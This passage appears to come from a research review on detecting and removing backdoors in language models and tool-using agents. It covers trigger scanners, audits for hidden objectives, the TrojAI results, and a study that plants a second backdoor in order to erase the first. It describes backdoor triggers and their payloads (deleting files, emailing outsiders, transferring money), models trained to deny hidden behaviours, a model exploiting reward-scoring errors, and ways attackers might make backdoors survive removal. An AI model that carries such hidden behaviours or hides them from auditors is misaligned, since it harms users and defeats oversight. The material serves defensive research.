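$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big],$$

where the Greek letters are weights. The first term measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it reads the question. This is surprisingly low for a real trigger, which a backdoored model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second measures how uncertain the model is about its output, as STRIP does for images. The third measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer.

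Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed text, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small number for estimating a false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 21%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of passing all of them, because

$$(1-0.21)^{13} \approx 0.05 .$$

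The other six models wrote insecure code, and the scanner detected five of them. In one, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Inexact triggers often worked in other models too. The smallest model produced its payload about half the time when given a single token of the trigger, so a scanner may not need to recover the whole string. The researchers point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

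The new scanner did better than two earlier methods on the same models. One of those methods, ICLScan, requires knowing the payload in advance. It detected none of six small backdoored Qwen models, while the new scanner detected four.

The scanner searches for a trigger without knowing the payload, but its final decision depends on the kind of payload the defender expects. For fixed text, the scanner measures how similar the answers become to one another. For code, it runs a program that looks for known security flaws. A scanner for agents would need another test that runs each candidate trigger in a harness and checks the resulting tool calls. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not build one, so their detection rates apply only to text and code.

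Kerkoporta may also be harder to scan for. Its trigger appears in tool results, which the model learns to react to but not to write, so the scan's first step may have less to extract. In that later study, Syros and colleagues, including Bullwinkel and Severi, write that no established procedure can certify a downloaded model as free of backdoors.

### Triggers that are ideas

Memorisation helps most when the trigger is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviours in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of the 512 outputs the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about a book title and would not have activated the payload.

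This tested only part of the scanner, and it used one setting for choosing words where Bullwinkel and colleagues used 510. But it shows how little a model's outputs may reveal about a backdoor when many different sentences can trigger it. The paper's own method, which compares activations between models, ranked that one output second of the 512. The outputs ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so a defender would still have had to recognise which of the three mattered.

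Qin, Hua and colleagues studied how a defender who already knows the harmful action could find a trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would produce the action, then interpreted those changes to identify the trigger. This worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

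### Audits for hidden behaviour

An auditor may not know whether the problem is a backdoor at all. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors in this position, using a single model that had learned a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams investigated the model without being told its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and failed. The exercise included no clean models, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

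In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of audit on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per audit. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

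| Investigator's tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many first words for the model's own answer | 51.6% |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful methods, a second language model wrote the prompts in bulk. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the investigator, which sometimes underused the tool or failed to draw the right conclusion from its output.

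The results depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the model had learned from documents describing the behaviour. For models that had learned from example conversations, the improvement over ordinary chat was modest, and it largely disappeared after the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess. An attacker would probably plant a backdoor using examples, as in nearly all the attacks on agents described so far.

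*AuditBench* is also an imperfect guide to backdoors, because some of its behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary answers and need no trigger. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a clean model. The hidden behaviours affected how the models answered in conversation, and neither audit tested a tool-using agent with a planted sequence of actions.

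### The American TrojAI programme

The TrojAI programme did test agents, though these were small and moved around simulated worlds. Between 2020 and 2024, research teams competed to detect backdoors in finished models. In each round, teams developed detectors on example models, and the organisers then ran the detectors on models the teams had not seen. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, two strategies emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's parameters without running it. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the payload, as Neural Cleanse does.

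In three rounds, the payload was a course of action. In the first, a cross of lava squares made the agent walk into the lava, as in Vyas and colleagues' grid world. In the second, the agent had to remember an object and find the same one at the end of a corridor. A pattern of colours on the walls made it go to the wrong object, even after the pattern was out of sight. In the third, a wheeled robot drove towards an obstacle instead of its target when other moving objects followed or flanked it.

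| Round | Models | Detectors included | Average AUROC | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava grid (2023) | 296 | 19 | 0.989 | – |
| Remembered object (2024) | 48 | 17 | 0.947 | 87% |
| Wheeled robot (2024) | 80 | 8 | 0.950 | 90% |

The last column is derived from the published accuracy breakdowns. It combines missed backdoors with false alarms, and the analysis of these rounds does not separate them.

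These are among the best results for any agent backdoor, probably because the detectors examined the policy's weights. A detector that does this doesn't have to recognise the harmful sequence of actions, so it matters less how long that sequence is or how ordinary each step looks.

The averages also make detection look easier than it is. They include only detectors with an AUROC of at least 0.85, because the analysts wanted to study what made models difficult for good detectors. The teams could practice on example models of the same kind, which someone who downloads an unfamiliar agent would not have. The policies were tiny compared with language models, and weight analysis works best on small models with such examples for comparison. In the second and third rounds, detectors were less accurate on the agents that performed their tasks best, so an attacker who trains a backdoored agent well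 may also make it harder to find.

In an October 2024 round on large language models, the detectors' AUROCs were below 0.6, not far above chance. The final report calls these models an unsolved security problem, because they accept so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. None of the rounds the report analyses involved a language model that used tools.

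The programme also found that untampered models can have "natural" trojans. An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and someone could exploit that shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. Trigger inversion may find such a weakness in a model nobody has attacked. An operator might still want to know about it, but couldn't take it as evidence of sabotage.

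The evaluation team tried to produce an agent that develops a hidden harmful behaviour without anyone planting it. They built simple environments that rewarded an agent for behaving well while an observer was present and then turning against it. No agent learned to do this by itself, although planting the same behaviour was easy. The programme's detectors were therefore tested only on backdoors that people had built on purpose, a limitation shared by the work on probes.

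### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

If a search finds nothing, or finds something suspicious but no trigger, the defender can still try to remove any backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning is a poor choice because BadAgent's backdoors survived training on clean data and Kerkoporta's survived further training by the attacker.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for removing an unknown backdoor. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger, hoping this will remove both backdoors. Unlike the audits of language models, this study used agents that call tools.

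All the agents were based on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and worked in simulated settings for daily life, office work and banking. A trigger could be the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal style of writing. The payloads included deleting files, emailing an outsider and transferring money. The defender's backdoors never used the attacker's triggers or payloads, because a real defender wouldn't know them.

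Each backdoored agent also output a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before it acted on its trigger, so Huang and colleagues could measure separately whether the agent recognised the trigger and whether it carried out the payload. The table shows what happened to the original backdoor after the first stage, in which the defender plants a second backdoor.

| Outcome | Experiments |
|---|---|
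| Erased: the payload almost never occurs, and the agent mostly doesn't announce the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouted: the agent still announces the trigger but no longer carries out the original payload | 19 |
| Partial: the backdoor is weaker but not gone | 10 |
| Persistent: the original payload still occurs in at least half of triggered cases | 15 |
| The defender's backdoor didn't take hold | 15 |
| **Total** | **115** |

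The paper's summary reports that the first stage erased about 56% of backdoors across 115 experiments, but that percentage covers only the 100 experiments in which the defender's backdoor took hold. Across all 115, the rate was 49%. Excluding the other 15 is reasonable because defenders can test their own backdoor and try again if it doesn't work. The other three outcomes account for the remaining 44% of the 100 experiments.

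Even the 56 may be slightly too high. In some of these cases, the agent stopped announcing the original trigger but responded to it with the defender's payload. The defender's payloads came from the same list of harmful actions as the attacker's, so a defender who stopped after the first stage could be left with an agent that still responds to the original trigger with a harmful action, such as emptying a different folder.

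In eight of the 19 rerouted cases, the old trigger caused the new payload at least half the time. Only these fit Huang and colleagues' description of rerouting as a takeover, in which the old trigger acquires the new payload. In the other eleven, the old trigger caused the new payload less often, and the agent frequently announced the trigger without carrying out either payload. Takeovers were more common when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages (six of ten cases, compared with two of nine for different types). The agent announced all triggers of one type with the same phrase, so the second backdoor probably replaced the action that followed that phrase.

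This would also explain the clearest pattern in the results, that the original backdoor never persisted when the two triggers were of the same type. A defender could try to exploit this by planting one backdoor of each type, but the study covered only four types, and a real attacker could use a type the defender hasn't thought of.

### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

In the second stage, the defender trains the agent on examples that contain the known trigger but no harmful action. Huang and colleagues compared two versions. In one, the agent does the user's task without mentioning the trigger. In the other, it announces the trigger, declines to carry out the payload and then does the task.

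| Training in the second stage | Original payload in fewer than 5% of triggered cases |
|---|---|
| Ignore the trigger | 21 of 22 runs |
| Announce the trigger and refuse | 14 of 18 runs |

The defender's own payload disappeared in 37 of the 40 runs and occurred in 1–2% of triggered cases in the other three. The cleaned agents completed harmless tasks at about the same rate as the original model, which completed 50% to 69% of them, depending on the setting.

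The results in the table are impressive for a defender who doesn't know the original trigger, but they overstate what the second stage adds, because the 40 runs over-represent cases in which the original backdoor was no longer persistent after the first stage.

The paper reports recognition of the defender's trigger for three of the refusing agents. All three still recognized the trigger 100% of the time but no longer carried out the payload, because training rewarded them for announcing the trigger and changed only what they did next. A backdoor has at least two parts, one that detects the trigger and one that links detection to an action, and training can break the link while leaving the detector in place.

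Something similar can happen to the original backdoor, which the defender never trains on directly. Huang and colleagues examined an agent that had learned to transfer money when the user connected from certain internet addresses. After both stages, it responded normally to users connecting from those addresses. But when the researchers translated the agent's activations into the words they favour, they still found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers. They showed this for one agent, so it isn't clear how common such traces are.

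*LLM Forensics* (2026) found the same separation in simpler models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, which switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the language switch.

A probe that detects when an agent recognises a trigger could therefore flag an agent that no longer misbehaves. That warning might still be useful, since the rerouted cases show that later training can attach a new action to a trigger the agent still recognises. Nobody has tested how easily an attacker could restore the original action in a cleaned agent.

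### What the defender can't check

Huang and colleagues could measure all this because they knew the original triggers. A real defender wouldn't know them and would see the agent behave normally both before and after the two stages. The method treats a suspected backdoor without confirming that one existed or that it is gone.

Whether removal succeeds may also depend on choices that only the attacker controls. The researchers took five backdoors that had strongly resisted the first stage and planted them again with the same triggers and payloads, but used example runs written by a different language model. The new backdoors initially worked just as well, but the first stage erased four of them. Five cases are too few to measure the effect, but they suggest that an attacker could search for training examples that make a backdoor harder to remove. All the experiments used one model and one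 test environment, and none of the attackers adapted to the defence. In *Sleeper Agents*, the largest models were the most resistant, so results from an 8-billion-parameter model may not hold for much larger agents.

### Several backdoors in one agent

An attacker can also plant several backdoors and hope that some survive. Huang and colleagues trained agents with two, three or four backdoors, then added the defender's backdoor as before. The first stage erased 28 of the attacker's 78 backdoors (36%), compared with 56% when an agent had just one. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or weakened.

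The second stage again did much better. In agents where some of the original backdoors had survived, training away only the defender's backdoor brought the original payloads below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. When the defender was also given one of the original triggers, training the agent to ignore it always removed that trigger's backdoor and disabled 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same agents.

A defender needs all of them to go, however, and an 87% success rate for each is less comfortable when there are several. If an agent has three other backdoors and each disappears independently, the chance of removing all three is

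$$\left(\tfrac{52}{60}\right)^{3} \approx 65\% .$$

The failures clustered around particular triggers rather than occurring independently. Removing a backdoor triggered by a location, a language or a formal style usually disabled the agent's other backdoors. Removing one triggered by internet addresses was the least effective at disabling the others. In one agent that had its internet-address backdoor removed, a request in French still caused a money transfer every time.
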